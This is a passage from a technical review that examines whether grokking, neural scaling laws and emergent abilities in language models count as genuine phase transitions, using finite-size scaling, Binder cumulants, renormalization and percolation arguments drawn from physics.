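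The sequence of increasingly large systems is easy to define for the perceptron, where the numbers of weights and examples grow together at a fixed ratio. Practical networks have no comparable rule, and the choice of sequence can determine whether there is a phase transition. It did for the always-true conjunction, whose learning curve sharpens on one horizontal axis but keeps its width on another.

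The control parameter has to be separate from size because the evidence is how the curve changes from one size to the next. A magnet has a full curve of magnetization against temperature at every size. A plot of performance against network size is a single curve, so there is no other curve to compare its steepness with.

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, varied the control parameter and the size separately in an experiment on handwritten digits. Their control parameter was the dropout rate, the share of hidden units switched off at random. Dropout normally applies only during training, but they also applied it during testing. They used the number of training images, from 10,000 to 60,000, as the size. With 10 per cent dropout in training, they plotted test error (measured by cross-entropy loss) against test dropout for different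 numbers of images, and the curves crossed at a dropout rate of about 60 per cent. More data reduced the error below that rate and increased it above.

The order parameter must differ between the two phases, and that difference must persist as the system grows. Its scale should also mean the same thing at every size. The overlap R meets both conditions, since it always runs from 0 to 1 and its jump does not shrink in a large perceptron. A quantity whose range widens with size is harder to interpret, because its curve can become steeper even when the width of the transition stays the same.

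### How fast a jump sharpens

The simplest example has only two states, one poor and one good. Suppose their free energies differ by N(α − α_c), in units of temperature, with the good state favoured above the critical load α_c. The student is then in the good state with probability

1/(1 + e^(−N(α − α_c))).

This rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a window of width 4.4/N. The table also shows how often the student is in the good state at a load 0.01 above the critical value.

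| Number of weights N | Width of the 10–90% window | Probability of the good state at α_c + 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.0044 | 0.99995 |
| 10,000 | 0.00044 | Almost exactly 1 |

Someone who varied the load in steps of 0.01 would see a rounded curve for 100 weights and a clean jump for 1,000. The second curve is also smooth, but its rounded part is narrower than the steps.

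All these curves fall onto one curve when plotted against N(α − α_c) instead of α. Physicists call this a data collapse. It is the basis of finite-size scaling, which infers the behavior of an infinite system from how finite ones change with size. For a continuous transition, the corresponding axis is (α − α_c)L^(1/ν), where L is the length of the system and the exponent ν describes how quickly the correlation length grows near the transition. The correlation length is the distance over which fluctuations are linked. The transition becomes rounded when this distance is comparable to L.

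The example also illustrates Batterman's argument, because the result depends on the order of the two limits. If N goes to infinity first, the good state has probability 1 at every load above α_c, however close, which produces a jump. If the load approaches α_c first, the probability goes to one half at every finite N, and there is no jump.

It also satisfies the definition based on zeros, with α in place of temperature. The partition function is proportional to 1 + e^(N(α − α_c)), which is zero at α = α_c ± iπ/N, α_c ± 3iπ/N and so on. These zeros lie on a line perpendicular to the real axis, with a density proportional to N. The nearest zero is 0.1 from the real axis for 32 weights and 0.003 for 1,000. As N grows, the nearest zeros approach the real axis, and the smooth curve turns into a jump.

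Learning problems have an additional source of rounding, because one random training set may need slightly more examples than another. Suppose the threshold varies between training sets with a standard deviation of 1/√N. The average curve then has a window of about 2.6/√N, which is 0.45 for 32 weights and 0.08 for 1,000. This window still shrinks to zero as N grows, but far more slowly than 4.4/N. This variation may be one reason the jump looked so gradual when researchers enumerated every student with up to 32 weights. Researchers therefore also have to say whether repeated runs share a training set.

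### Tests and how a transition can fail them

The tests go from the least demanding to the most demanding, and a proposed transition can fail at any of them.

**Sharpening.** The researcher plots the order parameter against the control parameter at several sizes and measures the width of the change. At a transition, the width shrinks towards zero as size increases, and the midpoint may shift but settles on a definite value. If the width levels off or the midpoint never settles, there is no transition. Sharpening alone is weak evidence, because a crossover can also get steeper over a limited range of sizes.

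**Crossing Binder cumulants.** This test, which the physicist Kurt Binder introduced in 1981, looks at how the order parameter m varies between repeated measurements at the same setting. The Binder cumulant is

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets are averages over those measurements. In a cold magnet, m is close to either +M or −M, so ⟨m⁴⟩ equals ⟨m²⟩² and U is 2/3. In a hot magnet, m follows a bell curve around zero, and U is 0. Enlarging the magnet pushes U towards 2/3 on the cold side and towards 0 on the hot side. The curves for different sizes therefore change order at the critical temperature, and they cross there. If they don't cross, or if the crossings of larger and larger pairs keep drifting, there is no common transition point.

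A crossing of some other quantity needs more careful interpretation. Pan and colleagues found that the test error scales as a power of the dataset size, with an exponent that changes sign as the dropout rate varies. Curves of error against dropout rate for different dataset sizes therefore all cross where the exponent is zero, even if the exponent varies smoothly. They become steeper only in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset size, which increases by about 20 per cent between 10,000 and 60,000 images. Pan and colleagues support their case for a continuous transition with a separate scaling analysis, but the crossing alone would not distinguish a singular change in the exponent from a smooth one.

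**Growing fluctuations.** Away from a transition, the variance of m falls roughly as 1/N, so N times the variance stays about the same. At a transition, N times the variance has a peak that grows with N. In the two-state example, let m be 0 in the poor state and 1 in the good one. The variance at α_c is then 1/4 at every size, so the peak grows in proportion to N, from 8 at N = 32 to 250 at N = 1,000. At a continuous transition, the peak grows as some other power of N. A peak that levels off as N increases suggests a crossover.

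**Two-peaked distributions.** The last test distinguishes first-order transitions from continuous ones. At a first-order transition, repeated measurements fall into two groups with few values between them, and fewer still as the system grows. For the ±1 perceptron at high temperature, the dip between the two peaks is still shallow at 32 weights. When the peaks are equally high, the least likely intermediate overlap is about one-sixth as probable as either peak. If the peaks merge as size increases, or never appear in large systems, the transition isn't first-order, though it may still be continuous.

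All four tests assume that repeated measurements find each state as often as its free energy implies, which may not be true of training runs. A set of runs can have two peaks because some of them are stuck in a metastable state, and the crossing can appear in the wrong place if a network lags behind its transition. One check is to approach the transition from both sides, once from random weights and once from a network that has already learned, and see whether the results agree.

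### Grokking at fifteen sizes

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this sequence of tests to a small transformer that learns modular addition, where numbers wrap around at a prime p. They used p as the size and the training fraction f, the share of the p² possible pairs that the network trains on, as the control parameter.

Their order parameter measures how concentrated the network's hidden activity is in a few directions. They recorded this activity for pairs outside the training set and divided its variance among independent directions. The order parameter is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the five strongest directions to the variance in all the others. It is 0 when the two are equal and 2.2 when the top five hold 90 per cent of the variance. Other researchers had found that networks that grok modular arithmetic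 switch from diffuse activity to a few wave-like patterns, so the order parameter should rise as a network learns the rule.

They made two sweeps, with 50 random starting points at every setting.

| | Coarse sweep | Fine sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Crossing of the Binder curves | 0.390 | 0.418 |
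| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Advantage of growing over saturating fluctuations (ΔAIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The order parameter changed more steeply as p increased, and the crossings did not drift significantly with size. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results on the coarse sweep, but their crossings were at somewhat higher fractions.

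To test the fluctuations, Bi and colleagues took the largest variance between runs at each prime p and fitted two curves to these peaks. One was a power of p, which grows without limit. The other was a constant times 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off, as the peaks would in a crossover. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Both curves have two adjustable parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on how closely they fit. With one peak per prime, a difference of 11.4 over 13 primes means that the saturating curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law. The difference of 16.8 over six primes means that it had about 16 times the squared error.

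It remained unclear whether the transition was first-order or continuous. On the coarse sweep, the lowest Binder value was compatible with zero, which Bi and colleagues read as leaning towards a continuous transition. At the two largest primes the lowest value became negative, as it often does at a first-order transition, but the runs at those primes formed a single group instead of two.

A few unusual runs can also make the Binder value negative. If 49 runs out of 50 have m = 1 and the last has m = 5, U is −1.05, but it would be 2/3 without that last run. Bi and colleagues treat the negative values with caution.

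### How far the evidence goes

These are among the few measurements on a trained network that could have counted against a transition, and several of them were consistent with one. Whether they match the tests physicists use depends on the details, starting with the factor that multiplies the variance. Physicists use the size of the system, whereas Bi and colleagues use the number of runs, which is always 50. This choice matters in the two-state example, although they say it does not affect their conclusion. With a constant multiplier, the peak in that example has the same height at every size, so a genuine first-order transition would look saturated. The growth they found must therefore come from m varying more between runs as p increases. That could reflect a transition, but it could also happen because their order parameter has no upper limit and reaches higher values at larger primes.

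The saturating curve is also a weak alternative to the power law, because it can never rise faster than in proportion to p. The comparison would still have favoured the power law if the peak had risen steeply at first and then levelled off beyond p = 397. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one simple form of crossover.

Another difficulty is that the Binder value depends on where the zero of the order parameter lies. For a magnet, the symmetry between up and down sets the zero, but here it depends on the decision to count five directions. If half the runs have m = 1 and half have m = 3, U is 0.45, but subtracting 1 from every value lowers it to 0.33. Bi and colleagues argue that the curves should still cross at a transition if the order parameter follows the standard scaling form, and they found consistent crossings with three directions instead of five. A data collapse tests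 that form directly, but theirs was unreliable because different pairs of sizes gave values of 1/ν from 0.5 to 3.0.

The most basic question is whether p is a size in the required sense. Bi and colleagues chose it because it enlarges one family of tasks while the network and the training method stay the same. They argue that changing the width or depth would compare different kinds of network. But in the perceptron, physicists enlarge the network and the data together. Here the hidden width is always 128. Between p = 53 and p = 397, the number of training pairs at f = 0.4 grows from about 1,100 to 63,000, while the number of weights rises by only about a fifth. The load, or number of examples per weight, therefore increases more than fortyfold along a series that is supposed to differ only in size.

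Because the width is fixed, the series also has no natural infinite limit. At some p the network will be too small to represent all the numbers, and the results will then reflect its capacity more than the transition. Bi and colleagues expect such competition from capacity limits at much larger primes and do not claim a thermodynamic limit. Without that limit, an incipient singularity has nothing to converge to. The measurements are evidence of orderly sharpening over a factor of 7.5 in p.

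The limit on training time may also have affected the result. Every run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. At f = 0.4 that allows more than 10,000 passes through the data for p = 53, but only about 320 for p = 397. If networks near the threshold take longer to grok, some runs at larger p may have ended too early. Longer runs at the largest primes would show whether the crossing moves.

### Merging neurons to measure exponents

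Seven months later, *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) approached the same task in another way, with the renormalization group, the method physicists use to calculate the exponents of continuous transitions. (This is not the team that compared pentagons and hexagons.)

In a magnet, the method replaces each block of neighbouring spins, say three by three, with a single spin that points the way the majority does. The result is a smaller magnet with a different coupling between neighbours. At the critical point the pattern of spins looks the same at every scale, so the coupling doesn't change. If the coupling starts slightly off its critical value, each round of merging moves it further away, and how fast it moves determines the exponents. Batterman holds that this method needs an infinite system. Lavis and colleagues reply that each step relates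 two finite systems, and that the coupling value that stays the same follows from the equations for a single step.

Hidden units have no neighbours, so Chen and colleagues had to define which units were next to each other. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on half of all input pairs for p = 97. From the loss, they calculated how strongly any two units affect each other's contribution, then placed the units on a line so that strongly coupled ones were close together. The closest 2.5 per cent of unit pairs were on average 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the most distant 2.5 per cent. They then merged neighbouring units in pairs and compared the couplings before and after.

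In this account, training time replaces temperature, and weight decay, the penalty on large weights, replaces the magnetic field. The order parameter is the sum of all squared weights. The transition is centred on epoch 145 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the average test accuracy of 30 runs rose fastest. One merging step enlarged differences by a factor of 1.62 along the time-like direction and 1.57 along the field-like direction. These two factors determine all five exponents in the right-hand column. The middle column gives separate estimates from the training runs.

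| What the exponent describes | Measured directly | From merging |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the loss before the centre | 0.549 | 0.556 |
| Change in the squared weights after the centre | 0.545 | 0.503 |
| Variance of the squared weights after the centre | 0.480 | 0.438 |
| Narrowing with the size p (ν) | 1.400 | 1.444 |
| Response to weight decay at the centre | 2.001 | 1.870 |

The estimates agree to within 10 per cent. To estimate ν, Chen and colleagues trained networks on seven values of p and recorded when each run first reached 50 per cent test accuracy. The spread of these times, relative to their mean, fell as p^(−1/ν). With ν = 1.4, doubling p makes the relative spread about 1.6 times narrower. The accuracy curves for the seven values also collapsed onto one curve when they rescaled them with the exponent from merging. Bi and colleagues had not obtained a reliable collapse.

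The agreement is striking, but it depends on several choices. The factor is actually −1.62, so the difference changes sign at every merging step. Chen and colleagues attribute this to describing the couplings with only two numbers, and they use only the size of the factor. They fitted the merging step to 65 combinations of epoch and weight decay, but weighted the fit so that the nine nearest the centre have more than 99 per cent of the influence. The direct estimates use a different range of epochs for each exponent. The range for the squared weights starts at epoch 180, when nearly every run has already reached 99 per cent accuracy, so that estimate describes what happens after grokking rather than its onset.

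A narrowing spread also has simpler explanations. Larger p means more training pairs, and averages over more examples vary less between runs. If the time to grok depended on an average over n independent examples, its relative spread would fall as 1/√n, or as 1/p, since n is proportional to p². The measured spread falls as p^(−0.71) instead, but a power law in p is not by itself a sign of critical behaviour. The starting weights and the choice of training pairs both changed between these runs, so their effects can't be separated. Bi and colleagues avoided this by using the same training pairs for all 50 runs at each setting.

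The main difficulty is using training time as a control parameter, since a network never settles at a given epoch. Chen and colleagues say that their trained networks are not samples from an equilibrium distribution and that their thermal terms are effective descriptions. In their data, the centre of the transition could be epoch 118, where the squared weights fluctuate most, or epoch 145, where accuracy rises fastest. If this is a phase transition, the gap between the two epochs, divided by their mean, should shrink as the system grows. Measuring that gap at several system sizes would test this directly.

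Bi and colleagues measure whether a network ends up with an organized internal pattern when trained on a given share of the data, while Chen and colleagues fix that share at one half and measure when the network generalizes. A sharp change in one measurement doesn't imply a sharp change in the other, and exponents from a continuous description of the timing can't show whether the change with data is first-order, as the change with training noise is in the model of Rubin and colleagues. Both studies keep the hidden width fixed while p grows. Repeating the sweep over training fractions with the width growing in proportion to p, at two or three ratios of width to p, would show whether the crossing settles on one value and whether that value depends on the ratio.

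## How many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve

The network in a grokking experiment learns one rule, but a language model learns many things at once, and researchers usually track its average error over all of them. That average tends to fall smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of weights or training examples. This pattern is called a scaling law. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that many separate jumps can add up to such a curve. They assume that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. If networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and the frequencies follow a power law, the average error follows a power law too.

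### Counting the learned skills

Suppose that every example requires exactly one skill, and that the share of examples requiring skill k is

p_k = C k^(−(a+1)),

where a is a positive number and the constant C makes the shares add up to 1. Among D training examples, about D p_k require skill k. Assume that the network learns the skill completely once this number reaches a threshold τ, and learns nothing of it before. The last skill learned, number n, then satisfies D p_n = τ, which gives

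n ∝ D^(1/(a+1)).

The network makes errors only on examples that require a later skill. Their share is

p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ (C/a) n^(−a) ∝ D^(−a/(a+1)).

For a = 0.5, the number of learned skills grows as D^(2/3) and the error falls as D^(−1/3). With a thousand times as many examples, the model learns 100 times as many skills and its error falls to a tenth. The following numbers assume a threshold of 100 examples per skill.

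| Training examples | Skills learned | Remaining error | Drop when the next skill arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 48% | 7 percentage points |
| 1 million | 244 | 4.9% | 0.01 points |
| 1 billion | About 24,500 | 0.49% | 0.00001 points |

The nth skill removes about a/n of the remaining error. The third skill makes a visible step in the curve, but the 245th lowers the error by only one part in 490. By then the curve looks smooth in any practical measurement, even though each skill is still learned all at once.

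Network size works similarly. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of weights, N, and its error falls as N^(−a). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this derivation to language models and points out that training repeatedly on the same text does not help with the rarest skills, because it adds no new examples of them.

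### Many separate parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input contains 100 random bits and a label that selects the subtask. Each subtask has its own set of three bits, and the network must tell whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the power law with a = 0.4.

In one experiment, networks with one hidden layer ranged in width from 10 to 500 units, and their training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The average error fell roughly as the theory predicts, while individual subtasks went from unlearned to learned around a particular width or amount of data. This shows that the mechanism can work in a real network, but only for data built to satisfy its assumptions.

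Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the assumed jump with an equation. In their model, the strength of a skill is the product of two adjustable weights. Measured as a fraction of its final value, the strength R_k grows under gradient descent as

dR_k/dt ∝ p_k R_k (1 − R_k).

This is the same equation that illustrated the escape from a saddle, and its solution is a smooth S-shaped curve. The frequency p_k only sets the speed. A skill that is half as frequent takes twice as long to appear and twice as long to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. The rise is no sharper for a rare skill than for a common one, relative to the wait before it, so these jumps are not phase transitions in the strict sense.

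Nam and colleagues first fitted one constant for each resource to networks that learned a single skill, and found that a skill took about 800 examples or four hidden units. They then tested the model on a network with 1,000 hidden units, trained on five parity skills with a = 0.6. With the fitted constants, the model predicted fairly well when each of the five skills would appear as training time, data or width increased. In a transformer trained with a = 0.9, the arrival time of the kth skill grew as k^1.9, as predicted. At that rate, the fifth skill takes about 21 times as long to appear as the first.

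The real network took longer than the model to complete each skill. Nam and colleagues attribute this to several hidden units contributing to the same skill, each following its own S-shaped curve at a different speed. Even the curve for a single skill is therefore a sum of several curves. When the researchers varied the amount of data, however, the network's skills appeared more abruptly than the model's.

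Skills can also arrive at different times because they differ in strength rather than frequency, as when hidden units specialize in order of their output weights. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient descent for a student network learning from a teacher with many hidden units, whose output weights fall as a power of their rank. The student learns each teacher unit abruptly, but the total error follows a smooth power law.

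### Percolation models

Percolation theory describes how randomly placed links join points into clusters. With few links, all the clusters are small. Above a threshold, one cluster contains a sizeable share of all the points, and that share grows continuously from zero as links are added. In an infinite system, this is a continuous phase transition.

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) applies percolation to a small transformer that learns an artificial language. The language has 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, both divided equally among ten classes. An entity can appear only with properties of its own class, and the training sentences show only some of the permitted pairs. Each pair that appears in a sentence links an entity to a property. Once these links join most of a class into one cluster, a learner could infer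 that the unseen pairs in that cluster are permitted too.

For E entities and K properties, the threshold is at about √(EK) links. A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties reaches it with roughly 400 of its 162,000 possible pairs. The size of the largest cluster changes abruptly at this threshold. The theory treats all permitted pairs as equally likely, so it does not depend on a power law for skill frequencies.

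When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, K, the point at which the transformer began to generalize to new descriptions shifted in proportion to √K, as predicted. Beyond that point, its accuracy rose gradually, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The point at which it became able to unscramble sentences containing such descriptions shifted in proportion to K^1.5, which they could not explain. The theory accounts for how one transition shifts but does not predict the training step at which it occurs. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) applies percolation to network size instead. In its model, a larger network can form intermediate solutions that open a path to better ones.

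Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, uses percolation to explain why skill frequencies might follow a power law. A cluster is a group of neighbouring data points that call for the same function. For high-dimensional data at the percolation threshold, the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^(−2), so a = 1. The predicted error falls as D^(−1/2), an exponent somewhat larger than the 0.37 that one analysis found for language models. Brill tested the theory on simulated clusters using nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts from the most similar training example, but did not test it on neural networks. The theory does not require real data to lie at the threshold, although Brill suggests that people may favour datasets that do because they are feasible to learn.

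### Gradual skills give the same total

In Brill's model the transition is in the structure of the data, and the learner improves gradually on each cluster. The total can still have the same exponent as it would with sudden learning. To see why, let g(m) be the share of a skill's error that remains after m examples of it. The total error is then

p_1 g(D p_1) + p_2 g(D p_2) + p_3 g(D p_3) + …

With a = 0.5, skill 100 is a thousand times rarer than skill 1, skill 200 a thousand times rarer than skill 2, and so on. After a thousandfold increase in data, skill 100 has had as many examples as skill 1 had before. There are now 100 times as many skills at each stage of learning, but each affects a thousandth as many examples, so the total error falls to a tenth. This argument works whether learning is sudden or gradual, as long as the function g falls faster than m^(−1/3). Otherwise, the most frequent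 skills would dominate the error.

For instance, let g(m) = 1/(1 + m/57). Half of a skill's error is gone after 57 examples, and reducing the error to 10 per cent takes 81 times as many examples as reducing it to 90 per cent. For the three amounts of data in the table above, the total errors are 46, 4.9 and 0.49 per cent, compared with 48, 4.9 and 0.49 per cent for sudden learning. A smooth total is therefore compatible with hidden jumps but is not evidence for them.

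The exponent also does not identify the mechanism. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "Domino" model, in which the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time. With a = 0.5, the error scales as training time to the power −1/3 in the quantization model and −1/2 in the Domino model. A measured exponent of −1/3 could therefore mean a = 0.5 in the quantization model or a = 1/3 in the Domino model.

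Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta in the Pythia language models, using sizes from 19 million to 6.4 billion weights. If predicting each token required a single quantum, the losses on individual tokens should fall into two groups, one for learned and one for unlearned quanta, but they did not. The loss on some tokens fell at one model size, but on most it fell at several. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, just as many genes can influence one trait. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small jumps can approximate any gradual curve. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process could be the simpler explanation.

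They then grouped tokens that seemed to rely on the same weights in the smallest model. The sizes of these groups fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of 1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the two values are consistent, but this is only weak support for the theory. The test measures only how often the model uses its skills, and those frequencies could follow a power law even if the model learned every skill gradually.

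### Measuring one skill at a time

Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by applying the test for two-peaked distributions to the loss on a single skill. They would need many runs, differing only in random seed, at each of several closely spaced amounts of data near the point where networks learn the skill. A jump would split the runs into two groups, whereas gradual learning would leave one group whose loss declines as data increases. Averaging the runs would hide this difference, as it did for the committee machines that Schwarze and Hertz trained. To be evidence for a phase transition, the jump would also have to become sharper in larger systems.

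Recent experiments have come closer to this measurement but have not completed it. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) followed 64 parity tasks that occurred with unequal frequency. The drop in total loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median drop for a single task. When a task combined two skills, its loss could fall in two steps with a pause between them. Minniti and colleagues also recovered candidate skills from a transformer that learned to write numbers as English words, and several developed in separate periods of training. They have not tested the approach on natural language, and they note that complex skills may develop gradually.

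Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divided the loss further, by individual token and by the direction in which the weights were moving. In a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, this method isolated the skill of carrying a digit. Carries made up 97 per cent of one group of tokens, compared with at most 51 per cent of any group when tokens were grouped by their ordinary loss curves. A model with 40 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, showed similar groups for grammatical constructions. But Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when improvement accelerates most, and a gradual curve has such a moment too. Their results are therefore better evidence that skills develop at different times than that each skill develops suddenly.

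The same caution applies to larger models. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, on 91 simple and composite tasks during training. Different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and usually learned composite tasks after their components. Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned when accuracy first passed a fixed threshold, because they wanted to measure the order of learning, not its sharpness. They also had only about 20 checkpoints per model, too few to resolve a brief transition.

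A sudden gain on one task can also have a gradual cause. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports networks that slowly developed useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, and then suddenly mastered the whole task. Researchers measuring a single skill should therefore track these internal features as well as the network's answers.

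## Whether jumps in language models fit the physics

In 2022 Jason Wei and co-authors defined an emergent ability of large language models as one that small models lack and large models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. In a typical plot, accuracy on a task such as arithmetic stays near chance over a range of model sizes and then rises steeply. Several later papers call these abilities phase transitions, although the 2022 definition involves neither a free energy nor an infinite system.

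### Jumps that come from scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the way researchers score answers can create such a jump. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 raises accuracy from 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 to 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90.

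| Chance that a token is right | Ten-token answers fully right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether such jumps depend on how performance is measured, using four models of the GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion weights. Accuracy on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. A model that gets each token right 30 per cent of the time gives a correct five-token answer about once in 400 attempts, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test.

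"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct option.

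Their formula has a further consequence that they do not discuss. They assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of weights, N, which makes the accuracy on an L-token answer

e^(−L(c/N)^b),

where b and c are positive constants. Multiplying L by ten has the same effect as dividing N by 10^(1/b). On the logarithmic axis that these plots use, a longer answer therefore moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. If b = 1, going from 10 to 90 per cent accuracy takes about 22 times as many weights, whether the answer has one token or a thousand. Such a jump is a crossover, at least if answer length is taken as the size of the system.

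Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 is not much use. A smoother score would be valuable if it could predict the jump, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In the 2022 paper, the loss of small models improved while their accuracy stayed near chance, but the improvement did not let the authors predict when accuracy would rise. Some jumps also remain under a smoother score. On a task that converts words into phonetic symbols, the loss itself had a large kink.

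Wei accepts that accuracy might rise smoothly if someone trained models of every intermediate size. Wei counts an ability as emergent if performance stays flat up to some size and the later rise can't be predicted from the flat part. A crossover can meet both conditions, so an ability can be emergent in this sense without a phase transition.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a middle position in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete whose jump height increases steadily with training while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Barak argues that the sharp rise still matters because many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require a long series of steps that must all succeed. Researchers often can't split such a task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it, so they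 may be able to predict a larger model's loss but not which new tasks it will solve.

### Many runs at each size

These arguments mostly rest on one trained model per size, because large models are expensive to train. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of training examples.

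In the main task, networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, the researchers had them write the digits in reverse order and gave them markers for each digit's position. They trained 200 networks at each of seven widths and eight depths.

At many sizes, the networks formed a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As networks got larger, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the average score and the share of networks with more than 20 per cent accuracy rose more gradually. For example, if failed runs score 5 per cent and successful ones 90 per cent, and the share of successes rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the average rises only from 39 to 56 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 per cent. A researcher who trains one network per size may see either a jump or a steady rise, depending on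 the random seeds.

The scoring method does not explain the two groups. Zhao and colleagues also took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over the test. The networks still fell into two groups, even though this measure has no threshold.

The second group appeared abruptly, once networks had at least three layers or two attention heads per layer. Every smaller network failed. Zhao and colleagues interpret this size as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most networks failed until the size was considerably larger, so training only one network per size would probably overestimate the minimum.

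In a counting task with 250 random seeds per network size, average accuracy fell and then rose as networks became wider, because the share of networks that succeeded fell and then recovered. The accuracy of the successful networks rose throughout.

Zhao and colleagues ran a test on real language models using Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They did this with 80 random replacements for each mixture.

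| Weights in the model | Share of MMLU in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Near zero in most runs |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | Two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Above 20% | Around 25% or more in all runs |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | Around 25% or more in all runs |

For the larger model, the paper reports 80 runs in one place and 20 in another. The loss on MMLU answers also formed distinct groups, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss of the same models had one smooth peak, so general differences in training success do not explain the groups.

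Each question has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 25 per cent. A model that scores near zero is not producing valid answers. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether the models have learned the answer format, although some models had also recovered a little knowledge. The remaining layers kept their original training, so the experiment shows how models relearn a skill after damage rather than how they first acquire it.

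A third task avoids this limitation because the networks learned it from scratch. They had to turn English statements into questions, and their training examples were consistent with two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Networks with three layers applied the correct rule about 70 per cent of the time. With six layers, most networks always applied it and a few always applied the other, depending on the random seed.

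### Why two groups are not enough

These experiments come close to testing a single skill with many seeds. The two groups resemble the coexisting phases of a first-order transition. As the control parameter changes, one group grows and the other shrinks, while the typical value within each group changes little.

But the size of each group measures only how often training from a random start ends in that group, and the failed runs may be stuck in a metastable state, as in the ±1 perceptron. One way to check is to take networks that have learned the skill and train them further on a mixture that usually leads to failure. Zhao and colleagues did not run this test.

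Outcomes can also fall into two groups without any collective behaviour. A tossed coin lands heads or tails and almost never on its edge, and small differences in the throw determine which. Bending the coin little by little changes the odds gradually. This is not a phase transition, because the change in odds does not become more abrupt in a larger system.

At a first-order transition, the change would become sharper as the system grows. The addition experiments cannot show such sharpening because only network size varies. The Qwen experiments come closer because the share of MMLU questions can serve as the control parameter and the number of weights as the size. The larger model learned the format at a lower share, so the midpoint of the change moved. Measuring whether the change also became sharper would take more closely spaced mixtures and at least three or four model sizes.

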